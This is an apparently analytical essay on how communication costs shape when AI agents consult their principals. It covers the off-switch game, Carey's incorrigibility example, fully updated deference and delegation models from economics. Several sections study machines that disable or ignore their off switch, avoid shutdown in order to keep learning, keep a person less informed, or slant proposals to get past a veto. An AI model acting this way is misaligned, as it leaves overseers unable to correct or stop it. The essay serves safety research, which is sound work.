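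In place of a common prior, they require what they call conversation calibration. Among the days on which the model has just given 70% and the doctor answers 60%, the outcome should occur on 60%. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, in each round, and for the model's replies to the doctor. If both parties meet this condition over a long enough run of days, then on all but a share δ of those days they agree within

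1/(ε²δ)

rounds. This is Aaronson's limit again, without the prior and without the impossible calculations. On the days when they agree, their final predictions are also more accurate on average than either party's first ones, and more so after longer conversations.

Collina and her co-authors give an efficient algorithm that makes any predictive model conversation-calibrated, whoever it is talking to, but there is no such algorithm for doctors. The condition on the human side is far weaker than perfect rationality, but a doctor who always moves halfway toward the model's prediction out of politeness could violate it. Establishing a record of calibration also requires many comparable cases with known outcomes, which a hospital has but the owner of a single database about to be restructured does not.

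People also dislike giving probabilities, and one version of the protocol doesn't require them. Each party names the action it thinks best, such as a treatment or a further test, and they agree when each considers the other's choice at most ε worse than its own. The limit falls to 1/(εδ) rounds, the most encouraging of all these limits for a busy principal, and it doesn't rise with the number of possible outcomes. For ε = δ = 0.1, it is 100 rounds instead of 1,000, or about 17 minutes at ten seconds a round.

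### Deciding can take less talk than agreeing

Consultation is usually meant to produce a decision, and the parties may not need to agree on any estimate to make a good one. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, August 2026) directly compares agreeing on an estimate with making a good decision. In one example, Alice and Bob each receive a whole number between 1 and k. The numbers either are equal or differ by one, and any particular equal pair is somewhat more likely than any particular unequal pair. A third party has to decide whether the numbers are equal.

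Alice and Bob need only two bits to determine whether their numbers are equal. Each reports whether their number is odd or even, and since the numbers differ by at most one, they are equal exactly when the reports match.

Suppose they follow Aumann's procedure, in which each repeatedly names the answer they think more likely. Someone who holds a 5 knows that the other number is 4, 5 or 6, so "different" is the better bet. Only someone who holds 1 or k, which have a single neighbour, will answer "equal". Both therefore nearly always begin with "different", from which each learns only that the other's number is not 1 or k. In the next round, 2 and k − 1 are the ends, and the range keeps narrowing in this way. With k = 1,000, this takes about 250 rounds on average, whereas telling each other the numbers would take ten bits each.

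Bedaywi and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Aaronson. Alice and Bob agree almost at once, since both answer "different" in the first round, but what they learn from agreeing eventually changes someone's answer. If they stopped at that first agreement, and each equal pair were one and a half times as likely as each unequal pair, they would be right only about 57% of the time.

The practical problem is to find the two-bit question, because the number of possible questions is astronomical. The main result is an algorithm that finds a reasonably short protocol in a reasonable time. It sorts each party's possible observations into groups, chosen so that the groups preserve nearly everything that matters for the expected payoff of each action. Each party then reports only which groups its observation belongs to. If the best conceivable protocol uses C bits and there are m actions,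 theirs comes within δ of the same payoff, where δ now stands for the permitted loss, using on the order of

2^C × min(m, 2^C)/δ²

bits. For C = 2, two actions and δ = 0.1, that is 800 bits with constants ignored, which is hardly brief next to the ideal two. But it stays the same whether k is a thousand or a billion. They also prove that, for perfect decisions, no efficient algorithm can avoid such an exponential increase in general unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly.

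An agent that knows which distinction determines the decision can therefore ask a very short question, however much else it knows. The result assumes that the parties want the same thing and that the algorithm has the probability of every pair of observations. The second assumption is strong when the agent is still trying to discover what its principal wants.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

None of the limits on agreement guarantees that the parties agree on something true. Aaronson requires only that their estimates match, so if their shared prior is badly wrong, they can share a bad estimate. Even a correct prior is not enough. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can be pictured as a payment that goes through only if exactly one of two settings is on. The agent sees one setting and the person sees the other. Each puts the chance at 50%,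 so they agree immediately, and repeating their estimates would teach them nothing. If they told each other their settings, they would be certain whether the payment would go through.

Bedaywi and colleagues give a more extreme example of the same problem. Two parties each hold a random number from 0 to 99 and have to name the last two digits of the sum. To each of them, every answer is equally likely, but the payoff is slightly higher if the sum ends in 00 and they name it. So both propose 00, and hearing each other's proposals never changes their answer, which is right one time in a hundred. If one party had shared its number, the other could have worked out the correct answer.

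In their later paper, Collina and her co-authors give a condition under which agreement combines what both parties know. Roughly, whenever some rule that uses both parties' information beats a constant guess, a rule that uses only one party's information must also beat it, if only slightly. The two settings don't meet this condition, because neither helps at all without the other. Many ordinary questions probably do, since most clues are useful on their own. A principal has reason to worry about cases in which the principal and the agent each think their own information is irrelevant.

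Exchanging actions takes less communication than exchanging probabilities, but it can also lose information. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, construct a chain of facts in which each new fact makes sense only given the previous ones. When two ideal reasoners exchange exact probabilities, they learn one more fact per round until they know everything relevant. When they exchange only their preferred actions, they tell each other so little that they quickly agree on the opening speaker's choice and repeat it forever. In a version with three facts, that choice differs in a quarter of cases from the one they would make with all the facts.

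Shi and colleagues also tested real language models in pairs on small mazes, where each model saw only half the cells. Three of the four models did no better when they stated probabilities than when they just proposed a move, and the fourth, GPT-4.1-mini, did only slightly better. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities. After four rounds, the success rate with corrected probabilities was at least double the rate with raw ones. Part of this gain required only a crude fix, since for GPT-5.4-nano, a rule that replaced unlikely moves with likely ones worked about as well as the correction.

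The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that longer explanations would help. Two of the models solved almost no mazes when they received their partner's whole response, including its reasoning, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it saw the entire maze. Both partners were models, and a person might make better use of a partner's reasoning. But the comparison supports one practical lesson of the theorems, that a short report the listener can rely on may be more useful than a full account.

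Even a low limit on the number of messages needed for agreement doesn't guarantee that each message is worth sending. In Aaronson's proof, each message before agreement reduces the average squared error of the latest estimate, but the reduction may be little more than δε², or 0.001 in the running example. If an agent loses 100 points for a squared error of 1, a reduction of 0.001 is worth a tenth of a point. An agent that loses more than that from ten seconds of waiting could do better to act at once, even if it knows that the two would agree within 1,000 messages.

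## The off-switch game when messages have a price

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine gains by waiting for a yes or a no, the shortest useful answer a principal can give. The researchers worried that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the objective once it is off. As Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers, put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Earlier attempts to adjust the objective had at best produced a robot that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

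In the off-switch game, the robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering one action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

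*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from Russell. An assistant could book Alice an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is then worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5.

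Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds for any rational human, meaning one who allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is then never worse than the other two moves, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. For a robot that would otherwise act, the gain from waiting is the probability that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm in those cases, because the human blocks exactly those cases. This works only if the human's choice depends on U. The chance that lightning will disable the robot gives it no reason to wait, because lightning is as likely to stop a good action as a harmful one.

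### Half the uncertainty, a twentieth of the gain

The theorem guarantees that waiting gains something, but the gain may be too small to pay for a question. Suppose the robot's belief about U follows a normal curve with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Let φ be the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ the area to the left of it. The gain from waiting for a rational human is then

σφ(1/σ) − [1 − Φ(1/σ)]

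which is 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083 for σ = 1, and 0.0270 − 0.0228 = 0.0042 for σ = 0.5.

| σ | Chance of harm | Average harm if harmful | Gain from waiting | Net gain if a question costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.525 | 0.083 | +0.073 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.187 | 0.004 | −0.006 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.056 | 0.000002 | −0.010 |

Halving the uncertainty makes harm one seventh as likely and just over a third as severe, so the gain from asking falls by a factor of about 20. Halving it again cuts the gain by a factor of about 2,400. At a price of 0.01, which is 1% of the action's expected value, the robot therefore asks in the first row but acts without asking in the second, even though the human is equally rational in both. The robot stops asking when σ falls to 0.58, where it still estimates a 4% chance of doing harm.

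The drop is this steep because a normal curve makes large surprises extremely unlikely. In the first hotel example, by contrast, halving the range around the same mean cuts the gain only from 8 to 2.25. If the robot with σ = 0.5 also allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that the action does damage of 100, its gain from waiting rises from 0.004 to 0.104. That is more than the gain at σ = 1, and it makes a question priced at 0.01 well worth asking again. How long a learning robot keeps asking therefore depends less on its typical error than on whether it still gives rare disasters meaningful probability.

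### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone. In their view, the car should not offer its small passenger a way to stop it. The car is nearly certain what it ought to do, and the toddler would hardly recognise a fault in its driving. For a normal belief with mean μ, the gain from waiting for a fallible human is

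σ²r − |μ|c

Here r is the average rate at which the human's probability of approving rises with U, and c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choices depend on U. The second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random.

Suppose the human misjudges U by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Waiting still gains 0.054 at σ = 1, but at σ = 0.5 the gain is 0.052 − 0.079 = −0.027, so the robot does better to act at once even if questions are free. By Bayes' rule, a less accurate adviser's answer can be worth nothing. Here it is worth less than nothing because a robot that waits must obey the human, whereas an agent that merely asks for information can hear the answer and then decide for itself.

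Neth adds that the robot may misunderstand a perfectly rational human. Suppose the booking assistant mishears Alice's "yes" as "no" and her "no" as "yes" at the same rate. In the first hotel example, asking is worthwhile as long as the assistant mishears less than 31% of the time. In the second, where it is already 90% sure, an error rate of 1.2% is enough to cancel the gain from asking.

Neth points out that even the claim that free information never hurts holds only under certain conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can have good reason to refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. An agent that isn't certain it will update by Bayes' rule can also have good reason to refuse, and no realistic agent should be certain of this, since exact updating is computationally intractable. Neth shows that such refusals are possible but doesn't show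 that they would be common.

### One more message

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give communication an explicit cost. An earlier reformulation, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), had allowed for an irrational human, but Benavoli and colleagues object that this human deliberately picks the worse option. The human in their model has real preferences and makes random errors when two options are close.

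In the paper's example, a robot cooks risotto for a human. The human first sends the robot a list of comparisons, such as preferring 6.5 units of butter to 3.5. From these the robot estimates how much the human would like any amount of butter, with a margin of error around each estimate. When the robot then has a new recipe to propose, it can cook that recipe, stay with the current one, or let the human choose between them.

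Every comparison in the opening list has a cost, but the human has already paid it whatever the robot does next. Letting the human choose takes one more message. The robot should therefore defer when

expected worth if the human chooses ≥ price of one message + expected worth of the better-looking recipe

This is the asking condition again. Comparisons show only which recipe the human prefers and give no absolute scale, so Benavoli and colleagues set the price as a fraction of the current recipe's worth. If the current recipe is worth 10, the new one has an expected worth of 11, and the fraction is one thousandth, the price is 0.01. If the human is rational, the decision is then the same as in the table above.

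A robot with no uncertainty never defers once messages cost anything, even if the human is perfectly rational. It already knows what the human would say, so asking has no benefit to offset the cost. When messages are free, the same robot is indifferent between deferring to a rational human and taking the better option itself, and it never defers to a human who makes errors.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who values the off switch should not penalise messages. People can only partly follow this advice. They can stop complaining about questions, but they can't reduce the time needed for a meeting or a briefing on a database.

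They also treat a robot that doesn't defer as one that has disabled its off switch, but a price on messages affects these two behaviours differently. An agent that skips a question to save 0.01 may still stop when its principal unexpectedly tells it to. By then the principal has already sent the message, so ignoring it saves nothing, and an objection the principal took the trouble to send is evidence that something is wrong. A price on questions therefore stops the agent from consulting well before it gives the agent any reason to resist a stop order, and the principal loses the chance to object to plans they haven't heard about.

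Their simulation tested the free-message case with a fallible human. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew a random set of tastes, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and gave these to four versions of the robot. Three estimated their uncertainty in different ways but made similar decisions. The fourth kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred.

The theory predicts exactly that result, so the simulation adds little as a test, but it illustrates where false certainty comes from. The fourth robot had the same 30 noisy preferences as the others, but it had no way to represent its uncertainty about the human's taste, so it calculated that the human's answer was worth nothing.

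### A machine that sees more than the person

So far the human has known everything relevant, but people who supervise a capable agent usually don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the machine information that the other lacks. Even with a rational person, identical goals and no penalty for asking, the machine may do better not to ask.

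In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the machine knows whether its deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code is worth 5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer.

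If the machine always waits, the person has to decide whether to approve code without knowing its type. The person's best rule is then to approve only on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, because the person can then infer from the waiting that the code is modern. If the machine could send one word naming the type, it would do best to wait every time, since the person could then decide every case correctly, for an average of 2.

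Garber and colleagues prove that extra messages never lower the payoff when both sides play as well as possible, since they can always ignore the additional messages. How often the machine asks is a separate matter. Another of their examples can be pictured as a choice about installing updates. The person knows which of four servers is in use, and the machine knows which of five updates is ready. All twenty combinations are equally likely, doing nothing is worth 0, and installing is worth the following:

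| Update | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Server 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +10 | −30 | +10 | −30 |
| A | +1 | +1 | −30 | −30 |
| B | +1 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| C | −30 | −30 | +1 | +1 |
| D | −30 | −30 | +1 | −30 |

In the first case, neither side can send the other anything beforehand. If the machine waits, the person learns only that it is waiting. To get the two payoffs of 10, the machine has to wait with update X, and the person has to say yes on servers 1 and 3 and no on the others. The person would then give the same answers for any other update. If the machine also waited with update B, the person would say yes on server 3 and lose 30. So the machine waits only with X and switches itself off with the other four. It asks in 4 of the 20 cases, and the average payoff is 1.

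The person can now send one bit in advance, indicating whether the server is one of the first two or one of the last two. On the first two, the machine can safely wait for the person's decision on B as well, because the person will say yes on server 1, where B is worth 1, and no on server 2, where it would do damage of 30. The machine can install A without asking, since A is worth 1 on both servers. The same reasoning applies to C and D on the last two servers. The machine now asks in 8 cases, installs without asking in 4 and switches itself off in 8. The payoff is 1.3, the highest possible, because every useful update is installed and no harmful one is.

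Removing that one bit therefore halves the number of questions. In this example, the machine does nothing when it no longer asks, so the person misses some useful updates but suffers no damage. The example also shows that a question may be worth asking only after the person has supplied some context.

Garber and colleagues claim that giving the machine more messages to send can also make it ask less. Their example doesn't quite establish this, because the machine can get the same payoff by always waiting. They do show that a better-informed person may get fewer questions. In a variant of the file game, the person can see either only the first digit of the version number or the whole number. Seeing the whole number raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, and the machine then asks about one of the two code types instead of both.

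These results assume that the person works out what the machine's silence or waiting implies. If the person doesn't, better information can lower the payoff. In another example, the payoff falls from one half to one third when the person sees the exact situation instead of a coarser description. A machine that serves such a person has an incentive to keep them less informed.

When messages are free, the best possible result can be reached either by the machine telling the person everything it has observed and letting them decide, or by the person telling the machine everything they know and letting it decide. But a more capable machine has usually observed far more than it can explain, while what the person knows may fit into a sentence. If messages have a cost, the second arrangement therefore costs less.

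### Once the agent has learned all it expects to learn

A learning agent normally becomes less uncertain over time, which gives it less reason to wait. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, objects to the whole approach on these grounds and calls the problem "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a machine that, through a design flaw, aims to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to shut it down and argue that it should let them, because they know the colour and it doesn't. The machine asks for the colour, and once it learns that the answer is red, it has no more reason to defer to them.

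The original game excludes this by allowing only three moves. The objection adds a fourth, in which the robot prevents the shutdown, finds out what the human knows, and then acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information in their model, and that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from them, and then decide. Suppose the robot with σ = 1 can discover U exactly by studying the human's past choices, at a cost of 0.002. It then comes out 0.081 ahead, compared with 0.073 if it asks at a cost of 0.01. It is as uncertain as before, but it doesn't ask. If it expects to learn this way later, it also has a reason to avoid being switched off in the meantime.

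Russell replied that the machine would still let people switch it off, because it starts from a weak prior over what they might want and converges only gradually. Yudkowsky answered that if the learning rule leads to an objective people don't want, the machine is no easier to stop just because it learned that objective from them.

Much of this dispute depends on whether the possibilities the machine considers include what people actually want. If they do, enough evidence will lead the machine to the right answer, and it will stop asking because it knows that answer. The person then loses the right to give permission, which matters, but still gets the outcome they want. If the possibilities leave out what people want, the machine settles on the best of the wrong ones and can become just as certain.

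Carey (2017) works through such a case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals from their behaviour. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The human knows which value is correct and can advise the machine. But one machine in ten has a sign error in its code, so it treats the risky action as worth either 2 or 54.

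The faulty machine is uncertain, as the theory recommends, but both values it considers possible exceed 1. No advice can change its choice, so it calculates that the human's answer is worth nothing. In 5% of all cases, it takes the risky action when the true value is −50. This lowers the average payoff by 2.5, and since no case can yield more than 2, no strategy the human chooses can make the average positive. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the machine expects more from continuing than from stopping and ignores the button.

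*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general no-go theorem. It covers agents that are uncertain about the state of the world but maximise expected reward as written, in settings where some catastrophes carry a positive reward. Uncertainty about the facts doesn't compensate for a wrong goal that the agent treats as certain.

One reply to the objection is that a sensible machine would never consider itself fully updated, because its model might be wrong. It could reserve some probability for mistakes it can't describe and treat a person's protest as a sign of one. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, the one-in-a-thousand chance of serious damage kept questions worthwhile long after ordinary uncertainty had faded.

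Carey doubts that designers can rely on this. The machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible values is intractable. Comparing the machine's predictions with the human's choices doesn't catch every error either. If the machine represents a good action and a bad one as the same action, it will predict the human's choices perfectly and pass the test, then perform the bad action every time.

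Carey's alternative is a machine that obeys a stop order regardless of what it calculates. The human in the example first orders the safe action. A working machine obeys, for a payoff of 1, and a faulty one disobeys until the human shuts it down, for a payoff of 0. The average payoff is 0.9. But if the faulty machine can take a route on which the button doesn't work, the loss of 2.5 returns. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't solve this. A large reward makes even a working machine shut down, and a reward that exactly matches what the machine gives up lets even a trivial advantage of avoiding the button decide what it does.

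Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, together with an agent that has no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks this is feasible but does not build it. The module would let a person stop the agent, but it would give the agent no reason to explain its plans or ask about them first.

### Why an overconfident agent undervalues asking

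An agent has to calculate the value of asking a question from its own estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose the true σ is 1 but an overconfident agent estimates it as 0.5. The agent correctly calculates from that estimate that an answer is worth 0.004, which is less than the message price of 0.01, so it acts without asking. With the true σ, the answer is worth 0.083, so the agent gives up 0.073 on every such decision.

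An agent that makes the opposite mistake, setting σ to 1 when it is really 0.5, pays 0.01 for answers worth 0.004. It loses 0.006 each time, less than a tenth of what the overconfident agent loses. But if the price rises to 0.08, the overconfident agent loses only 0.003 by not asking, while the underconfident one loses 0.076 whenever it asks. Designers should therefore prefer underconfident agents when the price is low and overconfident ones when it is high.

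Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its stated uncertainty matched its real uncertainty. Making it less certain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered its value to the human, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't ensure useful consultation just by making an agent more uncertain.

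Overconfidence also tends to last, because an agent that doesn't ask never hears the objections that would reveal its error. The agent that wrongly believes σ is 0.5 expects a rational principal to reject about 2 proposals in 100. If it asked about 100, the principal would reject about 16. If its confidence were justified, asking those 100 questions would lower its total payoff by a net 0.6 or so.

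The test works only if the agent treats the surplus of rejections as evidence about itself. If it instead concludes that the principal makes many mistakes, as the car does with the toddler, every further objection gives it another reason to stop asking.

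## Why a principal may prefer to delegate: cheap talk and costly talk

In the off-switch game, the machine decides whether to consult the person. The person can also end consultation by telling the agent to act without asking. Economists have studied this choice in firms, where managers depend on employees who know more than they do but want something slightly different. Their models imply that a principal often does better by delegating a decision than by taking advice and then deciding, even when the advice is free.

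Suppose an agent is working out how much server capacity a shop's website needs. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent knows θ from studying the traffic, while the shop's owner knows only the range. The owner's loss is the square of the gap between θ and the amount rented. The agent worries more about outages than the owner and wants to rent θ + b, so b measures the conflict of interest. An owner who decides alone should rent 0.5, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

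### Why a biased adviser has to be vague

If the owner asks for θ, the agent has a reason to overstate it. When b is 0.1 and the owner believes every answer, an agent that knows θ is 0.5 will say 0.6. An owner who sees through this will subtract 0.1, the agent will then add 0.2, and soon the owner can't learn θ from the exact numbers the agent reports.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that whatever information still gets through is coarse. In any equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the agent in effect cuts the range into intervals and reports only which one contains θ. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT course, derives the cut-off points aₙ for the case of the server:

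aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − aₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, two intervals fit into the range, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7. Three don't fit, because their lengths would add up to more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the range has length 1. So the agent says "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the owner rents 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". At θ = 0.3 the agent would like 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so it has no reason to misreport. The average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.031.

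When b is 0.25 or more, not even two intervals fit, and the agent's messages convey no information. The owner can't rely on a precise message, because the agent would gain by slanting it. Message length isn't the obstacle, since messages are free and can be as long as the agent likes. In Aaronson's model of agreement, by contrast, both parties are honest and the only difficulty is the number of messages.

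### Handing over the decision

If the owner lets the agent choose, the agent rents θ + b and the owner loses b² every time. At b = 0.1 the loss is 0.010, a third of the loss under the best cheap talk. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a principal prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent rather than communicate with it, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

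| Bias b | Deciding alone | Best cheap talk | Delegation | Delegation with a cap of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Cutting the bias from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the loss from delegation a hundred times smaller but the loss from talk only about nine times smaller. A slightly biased agent makes slightly wrong decisions, but its advice is still quite vague. In this example, the owner does better by delegating than by asking for advice wherever talk conveys anything, and better by delegating than by deciding alone until the bias b reaches 0.29.

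That crossover depends on how much the owner knows. If θ could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the owner should delegate up to a bias of 0.58. So as an agent takes on problems its principal understands less, the principal should accept more bias. This is the efficiency argument from the principal's side, and it holds even without communication costs.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the owner sets an upper limit on what the agent may rent. The agent then rents the amount it prefers, except at the top of the range, where that amount would exceed the cap. At b = 0.3, handing over the decision outright is worse than deciding alone, but delegation with a cap is clearly better than either. The owner states the cap once and doesn't need to hear about individual cases.

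Both Dessein's argument and the table assume that the owner knows b. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) considers an AI whose bias varies, and finds that under certain conditions the squared distance between the cap and the highest possible θ should equal the average squared bias. If b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the cap should be about 0.86, which lowers the average loss from 0.020 without a cap to 0.015. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the principal knows only that the bias is upward and below some maximum, and can limit the worst case by setting the rule as if the bias were at that maximum.

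Delegation works only if the owner leaves the agent's choice alone. When the agent rents 0.6, an owner who knows b can infer that 0.5 would have been enough and will be tempted to change it. If the owner does, the agent will ask for 0.7 next time, and both will be back to vague messages. Wolitzky explains that delegation can achieve more than cheap talk because the principal's decision no longer has to be the best one given what they have just learned.

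### Keeping a veto

Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the agent's proposals typically lowers the principal's payoff unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The server example suggests why. Suppose b is 0.1, the owner rents nothing after a veto, and θ is 0.05. The agent would like 0.15, but an owner who inferred θ from that proposal would refuse it, because 0 is closer to 0.05 than 0.15 is. The agent therefore proposes 0.25, as it would if θ were 0.15, and an owner who takes this at face value agrees. The owner ends up renting 0.20 too much, compared with 0.10 too much without the veto. A more suspicious owner will refuse some good proposals too.

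In the basic off-switch game, the human's veto did no harm because the robot shared the human's goals and had no reason to misrepresent its proposals. Even a small difference in goals gives it a reason to do so. But delegation does not dominate the veto in every model, as Marino (2007) showed in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*. An off switch is also mainly insurance against an agent whose goals turn out to be badly wrong, and Dessein makes an exception for such extreme conflict.

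### A wish the agent can't observe

The agent in this model knows everything that matters, and the owner has nothing to tell it. Suppose instead that the owner's ideal is θ + w, where w is a wish that only the owner knows, such as how much they would pay to avoid a slow website during a sale. It averages zero, has variance v and is unrelated to θ. A delegated agent still rents θ + b, so the owner now loses

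b² + v

on average. If the agent asks one question that reveals w, the loss falls back to b², so the question is worth v.

With b = 0.1 and v = 0.04, the owner loses 0.050 under silent delegation, but only 0.031, as before, by listening to the agent's vague report and then adding their own wish. This reverses Dessein's ranking, as does any v above 0.021 when b = 0.1. But under delegation with one question, the owner loses only 0.010 plus the cost of the question, so it may be best for the owner to give up the decision and still answer a question about what they want.

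A wish the agent can't observe has the same effect as a bias that varies from case to case. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* likewise gives the loss from an AI with full discretion and an uncertain bias as the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. The agent can reduce v only by learning about the owner, not by learning more about website traffic.

An answer may also reveal only part of what the owner wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) cites evidence that people differ widely in how well they can state their preferences to an AI agent, and that these differences affect the results. If the answer removes only half the variance, the question is worth v/2. The owner may even have a reason to misstate what they want, because asking for 0.1 less would exactly cancel the agent's bias if the agent believed the answer.

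### When understanding takes effort from both sides

Cheap talk takes no effort to send or understand. In *Modes of Communication*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2005) assume instead that communication takes effort from both sender and receiver. They give the example of a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. A reader with one minute to spare, or with little mathematics, learns almost nothing from the text and has to judge the author's reputation instead. With more time, more skill or a clearer proof, the reader can use the proof itself as evidence.

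In their model, the sender puts in effort x and the receiver effort y, and the receiver understands the message with probability xy, so each side's effort is wasted if the other makes none. If the receiver barely reads, the sender has little reason to write clearly, and an unclear text is hardly worth reading.

A simple version with illustrative numbers shows how fragile this can be. An agent explains a database restructuring to its principal, and each gains 100 if the principal understands it. The agent chooses an effort x and the principal an effort y, each between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's choice. The agent's effort costs it 50x², and the principal's costs 50y²/k, where k is the principal's ability to follow such explanations. The agent's best choice is then x = y, and the principal's is y = kx, up to the maximum of 1.

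If k is 1.01, any positive effort by one leads the other to put in slightly more, until both reach 1 and the principal understands everything. If k is 0.99, a principal who expects full effort from the agent puts in only 0.99. An agent that expects this also puts in 0.99, the principal responds with 0.98, and so on down to zero. A 2% fall in ability therefore reduces communication from full to none. Full effort at k = 0.99 would still give each of them a net gain of about 50, but they miss out on it because neither takes account of the other's benefit.

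The quadratic costs make this collapse unusually sharp. In Dewatripont and Tirole's own model, the two efforts first shrink together as the receiver's ability or either side's stake falls. If at least one effort also has a set-up cost, such as the time needed to learn what a project is about, communication breaks down suddenly at some threshold. With either kind of cost, a principal who slowly falls behind may get no gradual warning that the explanations are about to stop.

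The illustration also suggests ways to keep communication going. Suppose the agent writes its explanation first and the principal sees how clear it is before deciding how closely to read. At k = 0.99 the agent now gains by making full effort, because the principal reads a clear text more carefully, and the principal understands 99% of the time. In this version, communication continues until k falls to 0.5. Dewatripont and Tirole likewise find that both sides work harder when the receiver can see the sender's effort first. Communication also continues if explaining takes the agent no effort, or if its training makes it always explain as well as it can. The principal then reads with effort k, and understanding declines in step with ability instead of collapsing. AI agents that write easily may be closer to this case than human employees are, although a person must still do the reading.

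An early failure to communicate can also make later communication worse. In a two-stage version of the model, a receiver who doesn't understand the first explanation thinks it more likely that the sender has little at stake, and so puts less effort into understanding the next one. The sender then puts less effort into explaining it.

### Trusted enough to stop explaining

Dewatripont and Tirole show that whether explanations improve as the two sides' interests converge depends on what the receiver needs the explanation for. Closer interests always help when the receiver has to carry out a plan, because that requires understanding it. A subordinate who takes over a task, for instance, has to understand what the boss wants, so even delegation requires some communication from the boss. But a receiver who only has to approve a plan can do so without understanding it.

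Suppose a restructuring gains the principal 100 if it suits them and loses them 400 if it doesn't, and the agent wants approval either way but doesn't know whether the plan suits the principal. Without an explanation, the principal should approve only if the chance that the plan suits them is above 80%. At 79%, the agent has to explain, because otherwise the principal will refuse. If the principal understands nine explanations out of ten and the effort of reading is equivalent to losing 30, they gain 41 on average. At 81%, the principal approves without an explanation. The agent stops explaining, since an explanation could only lead to a refusal, and the principal's average gain falls to 5. It doesn't return to 41 until the chance that the plan suits them reaches about 88%.

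A principal can sometimes prevent this by refusing whatever they don't understand. Dewatripont and Tirole find that this can work if the agent knows whether its plan is good, because a missing explanation is then a bad sign. With the same numbers, the refusal is credible until the plans are good 90% of the time. Above 90%, the principal loses more by reading and refusing plans than by accepting the bad ones.

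In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A principal with formal authority can always overrule the agent, but one who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it for fear of picking something worse. If the principal investigates 10% of the proposals and the agent is well informed about 95%, the agent effectively decides 86% of them. Overload and urgency increase that share even if formal authority doesn't change.

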